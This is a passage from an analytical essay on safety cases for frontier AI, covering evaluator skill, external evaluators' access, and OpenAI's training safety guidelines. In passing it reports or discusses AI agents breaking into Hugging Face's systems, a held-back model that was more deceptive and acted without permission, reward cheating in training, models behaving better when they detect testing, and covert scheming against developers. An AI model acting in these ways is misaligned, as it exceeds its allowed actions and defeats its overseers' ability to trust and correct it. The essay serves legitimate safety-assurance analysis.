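An unskilled evaluator can miss a frontier model's abilities, much as an unskilled tester can miss faults in the insulin pump. The model may fail a task because the evaluator wrote an unclear prompt or gave it poor tools. The safety case would then include the false conclusion that the model cannot do something a more skilled user could soon get it to do.

METR acknowledged this when it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It reported that it had done the testing in a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and that it expected that more effort would bring out better performance. The evaluators were among the most experienced in the field, so an assessor would have learned less from their CVs than from this admission.

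Nobody outside the developer has much experience with a model that is a few weeks old, but the developer can help outside assessors use it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex coding software.

Any evaluation team is small compared with the public. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no team, however skilled, can find everything that internet users will find after release, and that companies should set their thresholds accordingly. For example, if a company would consider a model dangerous at a 40-hour horizon and thinks users could double the horizon its evaluators measure, it should act when they measure 20 hours. The doubling here is hypothetical, and a real company would struggle to justify any particular figure.

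A better test of the evaluators' skill would resemble the trial in which code reviewers look for planted faults. Someone could train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether the evaluators can elicit the ability without the password. As with planted faults, success would not prove that they could find an ability that nobody had hidden on purpose.

Years of experience are not a meaningful measure of competence when AI models do some of the assurance work, and a high score on a general benchmark is a poor substitute for results on the job itself. OpenAI, for example, plans to use agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, to find and repair flawed training tasks. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A safety case that relied on an evaluation designed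 by a model would need good evidence that the evaluation was useful.

### Time and access

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. So the restated constraint question matters here too, and METR's statement about o3 amounts to a "yes".

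Testing late is a problem even when testers have plenty of time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it does the deeper kind of evaluation it recommends. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, because an evaluation that starts after training can't prevent harm during training.

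Some outside evaluators now get much longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its people would work within OpenAI for four months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes similar agreements with METR and two other organisations, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's task is especially relevant to the argument from development process, because it will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations and look for what is missing. (Alignment is how far a model does what people want it to do.)

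With more time, the tighter limits may be on what evaluators can see and publish:

| Evaluation | Access or time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Several months of deep access | Some key findings redacted |
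| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, under agreed rules of access | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Writing about Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that some redacted findings were among those that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Outside readers can't check conclusions like these and have to rely on METR's reputation, so this becomes an argument from authority.

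Apollo's terms are better in one respect. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is allowed to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. He also considers the access weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A safety case that cites one of these evaluations should therefore list the evaluators' hours and what they asked for but did not get.

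### OpenAI's outline of a safety case

The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to apply safety cases to training itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and a model can learn to get the reward by cheating. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

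The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. The table sorts the main items by the kind of evidence they would give an assessor. It draws on that report and on Bu Shuqing's more detailed *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

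| Item | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviews of training data by people and software | Process |
| Keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders | Process |
| Alignment tests, including worst-case stress tests | Direct |
| Repeated attacks on the sandbox (the closed environment where the model runs) | Direct |
| Live monitoring for misaligned actions | Direct if someone measures how many it catches, otherwise process |
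| Tamper-proof records of what agents did | Process, though the records' contents are direct |
| A dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case | Process |
| Approval by senior leaders, each with a veto | Process |
| Access for auditors and internal oversight bodies | Process |
| Plans for pausing a run | Process |
| Experiments to find what caused an incident | Direct |
| Reports on incidents to staff and the public | Process |

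Seven of the twelve items are purely process evidence, three are direct evidence, and two could be either. Dividing the items differently would change the count, but the operational part would still be almost entirely about process.

In a safety case for a training run, the system that has to be safe includes the sandbox, the monitors and the person on call, so some procedures are part of the product. Under OpenAI's guidelines, for example, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The written rule is only process evidence, but if OpenAI set off a test priority alert, told the person on call to ignore it and recorded that the run stopped, that would be direct evidence that the pause works.

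The dissent report addresses independence, which Yuan and Kelly's three questions leave out. Someone other than the author of the safety case looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to the head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice-president, any of whom can stop the run. But all of them work for OpenAI, and an assessor would want to know how often anyone has used the veto.

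Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. But he doesn't believe that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries partly about the reliance on listing risks one by one. The insulin pump's hazard log has the same weakness, but the people who wrote it could at least learn about allergic reactions from earlier pumps. A more capable model may misbehave in ways that no earlier model did.

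OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. The company had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as explaining that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Holding the model back is some evidence that OpenAI acts on bad results, but direct evidence from tests of the model revealed the problem.

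### How much weight should process evidence carry?

There is a good argument that process evidence matters more for frontier models than for pumps. Unlike a pump, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. If so, every test can share the same weakness, and running more of them barely helps, as with the insulin pump's faulty oracle. Records of how the company trained the model don't depend on its behaviour in tests.

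Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) builds on this idea. It concerns models that covertly subvert their developers' attempts to align or control them, and it sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
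- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

An evaluator would investigate the first claim, which is about the training process, by looking at training data, reward rules and intermediate versions of the model. Only the second claim rests mainly on testing the finished model.

The opposing argument is that nobody knows whether these processes work. Airborne software has decades of experience behind its process, but OpenAI's guidelines were two months old in late November, and the company expected them to keep changing. It is hard to build up a record for a process that changes every few months. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls even the debate about frontier safety cases "nascent".

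Culture is another reason for doubt. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. Robinson argues that rules and laws are not enough and that AI companies need to change their culture, in an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He is one former employee, and OpenAI would presumably disagree. But the Nimrod safety case had a process too, and it failed largely because the people following it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

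The two arguments are compatible. The first shows that assessors of frontier models badly need good process evidence, and the second shows that they have little of it yet, which the need for it doesn't change. If neither the tests nor the process can support the claim that a model is safe, the right response is to restrict what the model can do or delay it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some process claims are much easier to trust than others. An evaluator with access to a training run's code and logs can check whether an automated grader could see the model's reasoning, without any record of past success. But the claim that people reviewed the training data properly is a judgement, and trusting it requires a track record. A company could start to build one now by planting flawed tasks in its training data and publishing how many its reviewers find.
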